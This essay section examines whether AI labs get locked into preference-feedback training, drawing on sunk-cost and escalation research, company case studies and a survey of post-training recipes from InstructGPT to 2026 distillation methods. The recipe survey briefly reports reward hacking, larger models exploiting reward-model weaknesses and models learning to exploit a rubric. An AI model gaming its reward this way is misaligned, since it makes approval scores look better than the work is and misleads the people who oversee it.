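The biggest difference between a lab and one of Arthur's adopters is that a lab chooses again with every new model. Its own earlier training runs supply most of the improvement that makes the established method attractive. A lab can therefore look ahead and build experience with another method, which a typist or a farmer acting alone could rarely do.

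Whether a lab should switch methods can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose method A has a starting payoff of 8 and method B a starting payoff of 10, and each earlier run of a method adds 0.1 to its payoff. A lab that has run A 30 times now gets 11 from A and would get 10 from B. If both methods keep improving at the same rate, B never catches up, and the lab is right to stay with A however far ahead it looks. But if A has stopped improving at 11, B matches it on its eleventh run and makes up its early losses by the twenty-first. A lab that plans for more than 21 runs should then switch, but it won't if it compares only current payoffs.

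Most training runs are small experiments. A team that completes one a day needs three weeks for twenty-one runs, provided that the lessons from small models hold for large ones. If a lab instead trained one model every three months, the same number would take more than five years. Labs also rebuild their models every few months, so old preference comparisons tie a lab to its method much less than typing habits tied typists to a keyboard layout.

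**Reusable software** weakens lock-in further. A typist's QWERTY skill was of little use on another keyboard, but a lab can use its reinforcement learning code for debate or for training on test results. In the same example, if every run of A also improves B by half as much, a lab that has only used A prefers it after more than 40 runs instead of more than 20. If everything carried over, the lab would never come to prefer A. Lock-in therefore depends on the alternative, and the barrier would be low for debate and much higher for a proposal as far from current practice as Scientist AI.

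Labs also don't need to use the same training methods as each other. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a railway gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours. Chatbot users, by contrast, don't care how the chatbot was trained, and a lab that stops using preference feedback doesn't lose compatibility with anyone. Labs still have some incentive to use a common method because they buy from the same labelling firms, hire from the same pool of researchers and draw on the same open code. David's point about typists applies here too, because staff trained in an unusual method may take that training to a rival.

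With only a handful of leading labs, one convincing result can persuade the others to adopt a method, as OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT did. A few firms can also agree to change in a way that thousands of typists and employers could not. But chance matters more with so few labs, because there are fewer independent choices to correct an early mistake, and competition gives each lab a reason to let another go first.

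The part of the keyboard story that applies best to labs is David's observation that manufacturers adapted to typists, because machines were cheaper to change than typists' habits. At a lab, code is getting cheaper to rewrite, while labelling contracts, guidelines and the habits of a specialist team change more slowly. If the same pattern holds, labs will adopt new methods in forms that suit their existing labellers and teams. OpenAI's use of AI-written critiques to help its existing labellers fits this pattern. A method that did without those people would be harder to adopt, even if its software were easy to write.

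In Arthur's model, adopters know the payoffs when they choose, but a lab has to estimate them, and the people making the estimates often built the method they are evaluating. Economists' models of competing technologies leave this out, although Sydow (2009) applied the idea of self-reinforcing paths to organisations and examined how organisations break away from such paths.

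## What studies of firms show about persisting with a failing course

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on people who must judge a course of action they chose themselves, much as a lab's researchers often judge a training method they built. Management researchers have studied a different problem, in which a company's skills, rules and beliefs kept it on an old course even though no single manager made an obvious mistake. Either problem could make a lab slow to leave preference-feedback training, but the two would need different remedies.

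### Staw's experiment on research funding

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because one is responsible for having chosen it. Research on it goes back largely to one role-playing exercise. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students make investment decisions for a company with falling earnings. Some students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The others were told that somebody else had made the choice. All of them then read five more years of results, which showed either that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept losing money, or the opposite. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

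*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) quotes figures showing that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly and 46.0% (about $9 million) if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited someone else's choice, which suggests that personal responsibility was part of the cause.

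The experiment doesn't show that these students chose badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that no participant had enough information to tell which division would earn more from the next dollar, and a division in trouble may need the money more. The lock-in claim about AI labs requires a delay that switching costs and reasonable doubt don't explain, and Staw's students had plenty of reason to doubt which division was the better investment.

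### How well the result has held up

Armstrong and colleagues gave Staw's case to 365 students, changing the investment from research to advertising or product design. They put everyone in the condition where Staw had found the strongest effect, so each student had made the first choice. The later results covered five years in some versions and five quarters in others, with the same figures.

| Decision and period of results | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
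|---|---|---|
| Research, five years (Staw) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years, first group | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, second group | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five years, third group | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, five quarters, second group | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five quarters, third group | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, five years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
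| Product design, five quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, students gave more to a division that had done well. The two exceptions were not statistically significant. Both used quarterly figures, so students may have thought fifteen months was too short to judge an investment. *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (McCain, 1986) argued from an experiment with 100 business students that escalation happens early and that people tend to cut their losses later. If so, the bias would make a lab persist with a failing method for a generation or two of models, but not indefinitely.

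Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reran Staw's case with all four of his conditions and 365 Polish-speaking participants. People gave more money to the division that had done well, whether or not they had made the first choice. Their skill with numbers and habit of checking their first answers made no difference. Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask the responsible participants to briefly justify their first choice in writing, because they thought that explaining a choice also makes people remember it better, which would confound the test. But if defending a choice is what makes people stick to it, this change removed the cause. Research leads at a lab usually have to defend their choices, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

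*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's online record of replications lists the study by Białek and colleagues as failed and one other, from 2022, as mixed. The effect of personal responsibility is therefore too uncertain to be the main explanation for a whole industry's behavior.

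### Money already spent

In the related but simpler sunk cost effect, people continue with something because they have already invested in it, even if someone else made the original decision. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this with questions in which the better choice is much clearer than in Staw's case.

In one scenario from Arkes and Blumer, an airline company has spent $10 million developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a radar-proof plane that is faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students who imagined being the airline's president, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget anyway. Another group imagined that the airline had not started the project and that an employee had proposed spending the last $1 million on it. Ten of the 60 agreed. Two further groups estimated the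 plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the company had already invested and 34% when it had not. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or came from a wish to justify continuing. Either way, a lab whose staff overrate their own method by a similar margin would misjudge whether to switch, even if it followed the break-even rule exactly.

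A question about a printing company comes closer to the choice a lab faces. For $10,000, the owner can buy a bankrupt competitor's press that is 50% faster than the company's current one and costs about half as much to run. Among students who read that the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those who read that the money had gone on a new press. Some who refused said they already had a good, expensive new press. Arkes and Blumer think people refuse in such cases because they don't want to appear wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* tried to replicate three of Arkes's later studies of this motive and reproduced the results of two.

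Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers another explanation. It assumes that each additional unit lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of x hurts by 2√x and a gain of x pleases by √x. Someone who has lost nothing will refuse a coin toss that would lose them 21 or win them 20, because the pain of losing would be 9.2 and the pleasure of winning only 4.5. Someone who is already 100 down feels a pain of 20. Losing the toss would raise that pain to 22 and winning would lower it to 17.9. The average is just under 20, so this person accepts the toss even though it loses half a unit on average. A team that thinks of last year's labelling budget as a loss to win back might approve another round of labelling for the same reason.

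These were answers to questionnaires, so Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment. They sold season tickets for a university theatre to the first 60 people who came to the window, and randomly charged each the full $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7. They then dropped six people who had bought as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for the $2-discount group and 3.29 for the $7-discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

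The evidence in this famous study is thin. The attendance differences in the first half of the season pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that people who paid more would go more often. In the overall analysis, attendance clearly fell over the season, but price had no significant effect. Any effect had disappeared after about six months.

Later work suggests that the sunk cost effect is real but varies with the setting. Wang's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, larger for information technology projects than for others. Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, so a meta-analysis can overstate an effect. The effect is also easier to find in hypothetical scenarios than in behaviour. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl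 and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical questions and the reverse when they made actual choices.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) also used actual choices. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect, but 23% kept the worse ticket. Ronayne and colleagues attribute about a third of this to people's tendency to overvalue what they own, which leaves roughly 15% of participants. Unlike Białek and colleagues, they found that people who stop to check their first answer differ in how they respond to past costs. In a lab where several people have to approve a decision, discussion might correct an error that 15% of people make. The error could go uncorrected if the person making it runs the team, or if everyone else depends on that person's estimates.

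Most participants in the older experiments were students, but Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested for escalation inside a working organization in 1989. According to Armstrong and colleagues, they found none and suspected that this was because the decision was familiar. Lab researchers are used to choosing training methods, but nobody has experience supervising a system that none of them can check. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one too soon.

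### When past spending is a good reason to continue

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that sensible people should often consider what they have already spent. Past spending can indicate how close a project is to success. A firm that has spent most of its money or time may also have too little left to try an alternative, and partners may be more willing to work with a firm known for finishing what it starts.

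The value of the information depends on the kind of project. Suppose a project will succeed after one to ten rounds of work, all equally likely. Each round costs 1 and success is worth 4. The expected cost at the start is 5.5, so nobody should begin. But someone who wrongly began and has worked through five rounds without success now faces one to five more, or three on average, and should continue. An observer might mistake this for the sunk cost effect.

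Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a method can work. If it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 15%. After five failures, the chance that the method can work has fallen to about 14%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 4%, so past spending without results is a reason to stop.

A lab that has trouble using comparisons to train models on long programs has to work out why. If labellers are rushing, each improvement in the labelling brings the lab closer to success. If people cannot judge such programs at all, as the 2023 survey of RLHF's limits suggests for difficult work, each failed attempt should lower the lab's confidence. Well-informed researchers could disagree about which explanation is right, and an outsider who saw the lab buy another batch of labels couldn't tell whether the lab was biased or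 had good reason for hope.

### Companies that were slow without a biased decision-maker

Leonard-Barton (1992), in *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*, studied 20 projects that developed new products and processes at five companies. She found that whatever a company did especially well could also get in the way of a project that needed something else. She looked for these strengths in employees' knowledge, in technical systems, in the way managers reward and organize work, and in shared beliefs about which work is important.

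At Hewlett-Packard, for example, engineers had long led product design, and marketing staff had less influence. When marketers showed shoppers an early DeskJet printer and returned with a list of suggested changes, the engineers accepted only a few. They changed their minds after visiting the shopping malls and hearing the same complaints in person. They had trusted a way of working that had served the company well, and had no failing investment to protect. Similarly, a lab's preference-training team might discount another group's report that labellers are approving wrong answers, and believe it only after watching experts grade those answers.

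Polaroid, the instant camera company, shows that owning a better technology may not be enough to save a company. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti described its history in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). Polaroid set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research and development budget on digital imaging. It had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera in 1992 but did not launch one until 1996. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

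Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to senior managers' beliefs about how the company made money. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and earned its profit on film. A digital camera used no film, and managers kept judging each proposal by the standard of the film business. One person they interviewed recalled senior managers asking why they should want a margin of 38% when film earned 70%. Polaroid had spent heavily on the new technology, so past spending on the old one doesn't explain the delay very well.

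The same could happen at a lab that pays for research on debate but decides what to release by asking which answers users prefer. Even if debate made models more accurate, the research might keep producing papers without changing the models the lab sells.

Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch, whose 2009 paper applied path dependence to organizations, describe how such a state comes about. At first an organization has a wide choice. Some event then sets off self-reinforcing processes, the range of realistic options narrows, and eventually the organization may be unable to take up a better one. They identify four such processes, and all four could operate at a lab:

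- Coordination. Teams that follow the same procedure work together more easily, so the data, training and evaluation groups all gain from a common recipe.
- Complementarity. Each asset makes the others more valuable, as when a good labelling tool increases the value of a reward model.
- Learning. Staff get better at what they do often and lose practice in other methods.
- Expectations. A new researcher chooses the method that other researchers seem likely to use.

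Each process makes sense for the people involved, which is why better individual judgment wouldn't stop it. Sydow and colleagues also stress that an organization in this state usually still has some choice, but within a narrower range. A lab might therefore move quickly from RLHF to DPO and then to AI feedback while still using only methods that depend on comparisons.

This research explains how organizations become rigid, but not how often it happens. Researchers pick cases like Polaroid because they ended badly, and a company that ignored a fashionable technology and turned out to be right gets less attention. An earlier launch might not have saved Polaroid either, since phones later took over much of the market for digital cameras. Experiments can compare people with and without a past investment, but nobody has shown that a bias in a fifteen-minute exercise lasts through years of meetings,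 budgets and arguments with colleagues.

### How Intel left memory chips

Intel started as a memory chip company, and Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) describes how it left that business. Intel's share of the market for the main type of memory chip fell from about 83% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984 as Japanese manufacturers took over. Its top managers did not decide to leave the market until 1985.

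By then, most of Intel's factory capacity had already moved to other products. Intel allocated capacity by a rule that favoured the products with the highest margin per silicon wafer. As memory prices fell, the rule shifted capacity to microprocessors, although memory was still central to the company's official strategy. The managers who applied the rule didn't need to admit, or even believe, that memory had failed.

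Andy Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled that the formal decision came out of a conversation with the chief executive, Gordon Moore. Grove asked what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both, and Moore answered that the newcomer would get out of memory. Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves. Thinking like newcomers let them set the past aside, much as one group in Arkes and Blumer's study could after being told that the company hadn't yet started on the plane.

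Intel's rule of giving factory capacity to the products with the highest margins worked for reasons that a lab may find hard to copy. The memory team didn't set chip prices, so it couldn't make its product look more profitable than it was. Intel also had microprocessors to move to. If a lab gave computing time to whichever method raised human approval the most, the rule would keep favouring preference feedback even after gains in approval no longer reflected gains in accuracy.

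### Exit criteria set in advance

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people more responsive to evidence that an earlier decision was bad. Setting a minimum target beforehand, and agreeing to change policy if it was missed, reduced commitment. Judging managers on how well they made the decision rather than how it turned out also helped, as did making a bad outcome less threatening to them.

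A lab's criterion needs a measure, a threshold, a date and an action. Before training a model, for example, the lab might agree to have experts with plenty of time check 400 randomly chosen programs that ordinary labellers approved. If more than 25% contain serious errors, the lab will stop using those labellers' comparisons to supply the reward for that kind of task in the next model. If the true error rate were 20%, the standard error would be 2 percentage points, and the result would exceed 25% less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 30%, the result would be 25% or lower less than 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a lab can do the same calculation before it has any results to defend.

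The threshold must not depend on the approval scores that the training raises. The lab also has to decide beforehand what it will do if no replacement is ready, such as keeping the model away from tasks where nobody can check its work. Otherwise, the team can miss its target and still argue that it has no choice but to continue. A fixed date can be wrong too, as the ten-round project shows, because a method may be close to success when time runs out. A lab can allow for this by writing down how much progress it expects by each date, so that it can tell a method that is late but improving as forecast from one that has stalled.

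### A different person judging continuation

If people escalate because they feel responsible, one remedy is to have someone else decide whether to go on. Barton and colleagues found conditional support for this in the working organization they studied. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested the same remedy in a 2022 study, which FORRT records as mixed.

People who had no part in starting a project can still want to continue it because of what has already been spent. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane as belonging to a company that the students had nothing to do with, 64% still wanted to finish it, compared with 5% when the company had not yet started. The share was higher, at 85%, when students imagined themselves as the company's president. Training in economics didn't help in another of their experiments. About a third of students in every group, including those who had recently studied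 sunk costs, chose a more expensive ski trip over one they expected to enjoy more.

A lab could therefore appoint a reviewer from outside the preference-training team with the authority to stop the work, and show them each method's remaining cost and expected results but not the amount already spent. They should still see past results, because earlier failures are evidence about whether the next attempt will work. The reviewer would then answer the question Grove put to Moore, whether a newcomer would choose this method today. An outsider will know less about the method, so the team should be able to correct factual mistakes but not make the final decision.

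### A funded second method

Neither remedy helps much if the lab has no alternative ready. Richard Nelson's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) argues for starting several approaches at once, learning from early trials, and dropping all but the best before full development. This can be worthwhile because early estimates of cost and quality are unreliable and early trials are usually cheap compared with full development.

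Suppose several methods look equally good beforehand, and their true values vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 10. A lab that tries two and keeps the better one gains 5.6 on average over picking one at random. A third trial adds about 2.8 more, and a fourth about 1.8. If each trial takes resources worth 2 on the same scale, the lab should try three methods.

This assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently, which is probably untrue of methods that rely on the same judges. If the methods' values have a correlation of 0.75, each gain halves, so a second method adds 2.8 and a third only 1.4. The lab should then try two, preferably with different weaknesses. Training guided by model internals would complement preference feedback better than a second way of collecting comparisons would, at least where it uses different labels from preference feedback.

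Sydow and colleagues say that, at a minimum, a firm needs one real alternative to leave a path. Polaroid had the technology for one, so a research budget alone doesn't meet that condition. At a lab that relies on preference feedback, a team working on a second alignment method would also need its own computing time, staff whose promotion doesn't depend on the preference-feedback team's leaders, and a way to get its method into a released model. The lab could reserve one small model in each generation for the second method and judge the results by tests that neither team designed.

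## How quickly AI labs have changed their training methods since 2022

Outsiders can check part of the lock-in claim against the dated technical reports that many developers publish with each new model. These reports usually list the stages of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a released one. Lambert and Timbers (2026) compared the best known of these reports in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* and concluded that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it.

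### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of March 2022 had three steps, which were training on demonstrations, training a reward model and optimizing against it with PPO. Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, kept all three and repeated the later steps over several rounds. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and Meta trained it on the answers the reward model scored highest before running PPO. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

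For Llama 3, from July 2024, Meta replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO) and used the reward model only to select answers. It ran six rounds of training, and each later round started from the best models of the previous one.

In November 2024, the Allen Institute released Tülu 3, which it trained first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then with DPO, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the team coined.

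For more than two and a half years, the leading published recipes changed how they used comparisons but still relied on them. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation about the survey, Lambert says that people took a while to move on from InstructGPT's three steps. That could be a sign of lock-in. But the survey covers only the recipes that labs published, not the methods they turned down, so it can't show whether they passed over something better in those years.

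### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made checkable answers central to its training method. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches without having seen any demonstrations. It also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read, so DeepSeek made the released model, R1, by alternating supervised stages with reinforcement learning.

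DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model, one of the four models used in PPO. The language model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training reinforces each answer according to how far its reward is above the group's average. If four of sixteen answers are correct and each correct one earns 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, before a rescaling step. If all sixteen are correct, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

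Some labs also dropped the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees with a viewer's explanation that a verified answer doesn't carry the same risk of over-optimization as a reward model's score. He also recalls that Tülu 3 learned mathematics without getting worse at other things. DeepSeek kept a version of the penalty for R1. The developers of Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, don't mention one when they describe their reinforcement learning.

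DPO became less common at about the same time. Timbers says that nearly everyone except the Allen Institute dropped it and put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning instead.

### Rubrics for work with no known answer

A program can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful. For such tasks many labs now use rubric rewards, in which an AI grader scores an answer against a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula:

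reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s is the score on one criterion and w is its weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 0.5 for naming the symptom that needs urgent care, 0.3 for the right dose and 0.2 for plain language. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose earns 0.7. The developer can see which criterion the answer missed, which they couldn't tell from a reward model's single score.

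Rubrics go back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers by a fixed set of written principles. Newer versions often use criteria written for each prompt. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric's wording affects the scores and that a model can learn to exploit a particular rubric.

DeepSeek went further with its V4 model, released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using reward models that return a single number, which had needed extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being trained also grades answers against rubrics, and the researchers train its grading along with its answering, using only a small set of human annotations. They report better results, though on their own system, and a model that grades itself may miss the errors it tends to make.

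### Specialist models merged into one

By late 2025, labs were training one model on mathematics, programming, web search, conversation and other tasks. Improving the model at one task could make it worse at another, which *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw" effect. To address this, Xiaomi's researchers trained a separate specialist model for each area, then had one general model learn from all of them, a method they named multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

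The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist for that subject, the teacher, then gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The student's reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the reward is +0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −1.39. If they agree, the reward is zero. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a test suite gives it one score for the whole program.

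Xiaomi's student model improved its score from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, coming close to its teacher's 74.2. Its score on a creative-writing test fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though its teacher there was an earlier version of itself. Merging reduced the see-saw effect but did not eliminate it, and the loss came in an area that is hard to check.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes two rounds of distillation, also with more than ten teachers. NVIDIA had found that each subject contributed too few examples when all subjects shared the same training batches. After the second round, the student had closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam,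 a set of hard academic questions.

NVIDIA's account also describes a difficulty with such a change. Its teams had developed the teacher and student models in parallel, often from different example answers, and the student could not learn well from a teacher whose style of reasoning differed from its own. Adding a brief round of supervised training on the teacher's kind of data helped. The student scored 44.4 on one test of web research with that step and 33.0 without it.

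The software was easier to adapt. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes distillation as a single-line modification of GRPO, because only the reward formula changes. Timbers says much the same after discussing it with colleagues, and DeepSeek's V4 system runs on the framework the company had built for its previous model. A lab that already had reinforcement learning code could therefore reuse most of it. Christiano had expected this for methods close to RLHF.

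### What remains of the 2022 recipe

| Part | 2022 (InstructGPT) | 2024 (Llama 3, Tülu 3) | 2026 (MiMo, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Contractors write them | Llama 3: mixed with the model's own best answers | Mostly answers that other models wrote |
| Human comparisons | Contractors rank answers | Llama 3: train the reward model and supply DPO. Tülu 3: an AI judge, GPT-4o, does the comparing | DeepSeek: few human annotations. NVIDIA: still in use for chat |
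| Reward model | A separate network that returns one number | Llama 3: only selects answers. Tülu 3: known answers in the last stage | Tests and known answers, AI graders with rubrics, and at NVIDIA a model that compares two answers |
| Optimizer | PPO | DPO, followed in Tülu 3 by reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning for the specialists, then distillation |

Lambert reads the change similarly. He says the field has moved on from nearly every part of the 2022 training method in four years, at least as far as outsiders can tell. He thinks some human preference data probably remains but guesses that model-written data plays a much bigger role.

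### How fast the changes spread

If the lock-in claim is right, the labs that have invested most in preference feedback should adopt new methods last. But OpenAI, whose staff built InstructGPT, released o1 in late 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 came out. OpenAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. One company isn't enough to disprove the claim, especially one with so much money and so many researchers, but OpenAI's experience with RLHF evidently didn't stop it from going first.

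For the other labs, the publication of the R1 recipe provides a common starting date. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3, its first reasoning model to follow this recipe, about ten months later. NVIDIA released *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of reasoning models, by May 2025, but its researchers describe *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), released in December, eleven months after R1, as their first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training.

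Distillation from specialists spread faster. Xiaomi published its method in January 2026, DeepSeek used it in April and NVIDIA in June, perhaps partly because all three companies already had large reinforcement learning systems, so the change took less work. DeepSeek had also been moving towards this method. Timbers recalls that an updated version of the company's V3 paper from 2025 already suggested training specialists, and V3.2 had six that December.

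Several labs did not adopt distillation from specialists. According to Lambert and Timbers, neither Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 nor Zhipu AI's GLM-5, both from early 2026, uses it. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June, has three specialists, but Microsoft combined them by ordinary supervised training on their written reasoning and then ran more reinforcement learning, so its recipe is closer to R1's than to V4's. Lambert calls the recipe conservative. Timbers thinks this was a good choice because he has repeatedly seen recipes collapse when a team changed too much at once.

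The Microsoft case does not fit the lock-in claim well. Lambert describes its builders as a new team, which would have little past investment to protect, yet they chose the older approach. Inexperience probably explains this better than attachment to that approach. Outsiders could mistake a cautious choice like this for lock-in.

These intervals are rough because a lab may finish training months before it publishes. Lambert also warns that reports may make recipes look more different than they are, since each lab decides what to describe.

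### The Allen Institute's ten months

The Allen Institute is the best-documented case of a team fitting a new method into an existing training recipe. It released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and OLMo 2 a month later. When asked how the team had moved from one to the other so quickly, Lambert said, "We just applied the recipe." R1 came out at the end of January 2025, and Olmo 3 followed in November with the same three stages as Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

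Timbers, who joined in time to work on Olmo 3, doesn't think this was slow. He says the gap was nine months, though the dates he gives are ten months apart. He calls that "not bad" compared with other model projects he has seen, but would have preferred six months.

Lambert disagrees. He says ten months would have been fast if the team had rebuilt R1's recipe. Instead, the team "ported reasoning into our existing recipe", which was easier and left less room for later improvement.

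He attributes this mainly to the institute's organization. Modern post-training depends on coordinating computing time, data and many people's work, and Olmo 3 was already close to the limit of what the institute could manage. He says the recipe stayed close to Tülu 3's because the organization chart hadn't really changed. With specialist training, by contrast, a company can give each specialist to a different group and add groups as it grows. Lambert and Timbers count this among the reasons the method caught on.

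The institute had a separate reason to keep DPO. It took many of Olmo 3's example answers from Chinese models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, and these differed a good deal from what its own model would have written. Lambert suspects that DPO smoothed out the resulting rough edges, and that labs with a cleaner process need it less. The training stages also depended on each other. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that one set of example answers gave worse results than another before DPO, but much better results after it. A team that tested the stages separately would have picked the wrong set, which makes such a recipe hard to change one piece at a time.

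Meanwhile, the comparisons used in the DPO stage had changed greatly. Geng and Lambert describe an experiment with a version of Tülu 3 that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. They paired answers from a small model, which solved 75.7%, with answers from an even smaller one, which solved 44.4%, and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Training the Tülu model to imitate the better answers lowered its score to 70.3%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%. The model learned from the difference between the paired answers, without a person or AI judging any individual answer. Olmo 3 used pairs of this kind, so although it kept a DPO stage, that stage no longer depended on human labellers.

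The institute's delay doesn't meet the test for lock-in. Preference feedback had not failed there, and although R1's method was public, Lambert isn't sure that it would have helped models as small as Olmo 3, the largest of which had roughly 30 billion parameters. A shortage of organizational capacity did make switching harder, but NVIDIA, which has far more money, took about as long to scale up. Still, the existing recipe determined the form of the new method, much as typewriter makers fitted their machines to typists who had already learned QWERTY. By the summer of 2026, when Lambert had left and Timbers was leaving, the institute had not scaled its recipe up to distillation from specialists.

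### NVIDIA changed almost everything except the comparisons

NVIDIA's frequent publications show how its training methods have changed. In May 2025 it trained Llama-Nemotron on science questions, then on instruction following, then with RLHF against a conventional reward model. In December, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, moved software engineering back into its own stage because those tasks ran too slowly to share a batch with others. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed two months later and used specialist models.

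NVIDIA kept using preference comparisons through these changes. Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super each had an RLHF stage. To train the research model described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a judge trained on preference data to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. Ultra's conversation specialist went through several rounds of RLHF. NVIDIA had noticed that larger models were better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so it built a larger judge.

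Timbers points out that the RLHF stage brought large gains in Nemotron 3 Super, even though such stages had gone out of fashion elsewhere. He suspects that fashion drives some changes in training recipes more than careful experiments do. If he is right, labs may sometimes drop preference feedback too early, which is the opposite of lock-in.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA gave an alignment teacher 30% of the distillation, more than any other teacher. Another 10% went to a copy of the student. Xiaomi had also used this method to stop the student from drifting, and it does a similar job to the old drift penalty. NVIDIA did not use distillation for the smaller Lightning model.

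### The data suppliers changed what they sell

Scale AI, which supplies data to Google DeepMind and Meta among others, seems to have changed its work along with its customers, although labelling companies could have held labs to the old method by promoting the preference comparisons they sell. In February 2026, Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's products for AI agents and reinforcement learning, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning. Six months earlier, the share was probably less than a quarter.

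The new work is building practice environments, such as a copy of a bank's website that supports nearly every step a customer might take. An AI agent attempts tasks there, and its successes feed back into training.

Rane has a stake in the figure, and it doesn't show that comparison work shrank. If Scale's training work had doubled from 100 units to 200 while the share of reinforcement learning rose from 24% to 52%, reinforcement learning would have grown from 24 units to 104, and everything else from 76 to 96. The statement does show that a large supplier could reorganize its business within about half a year.

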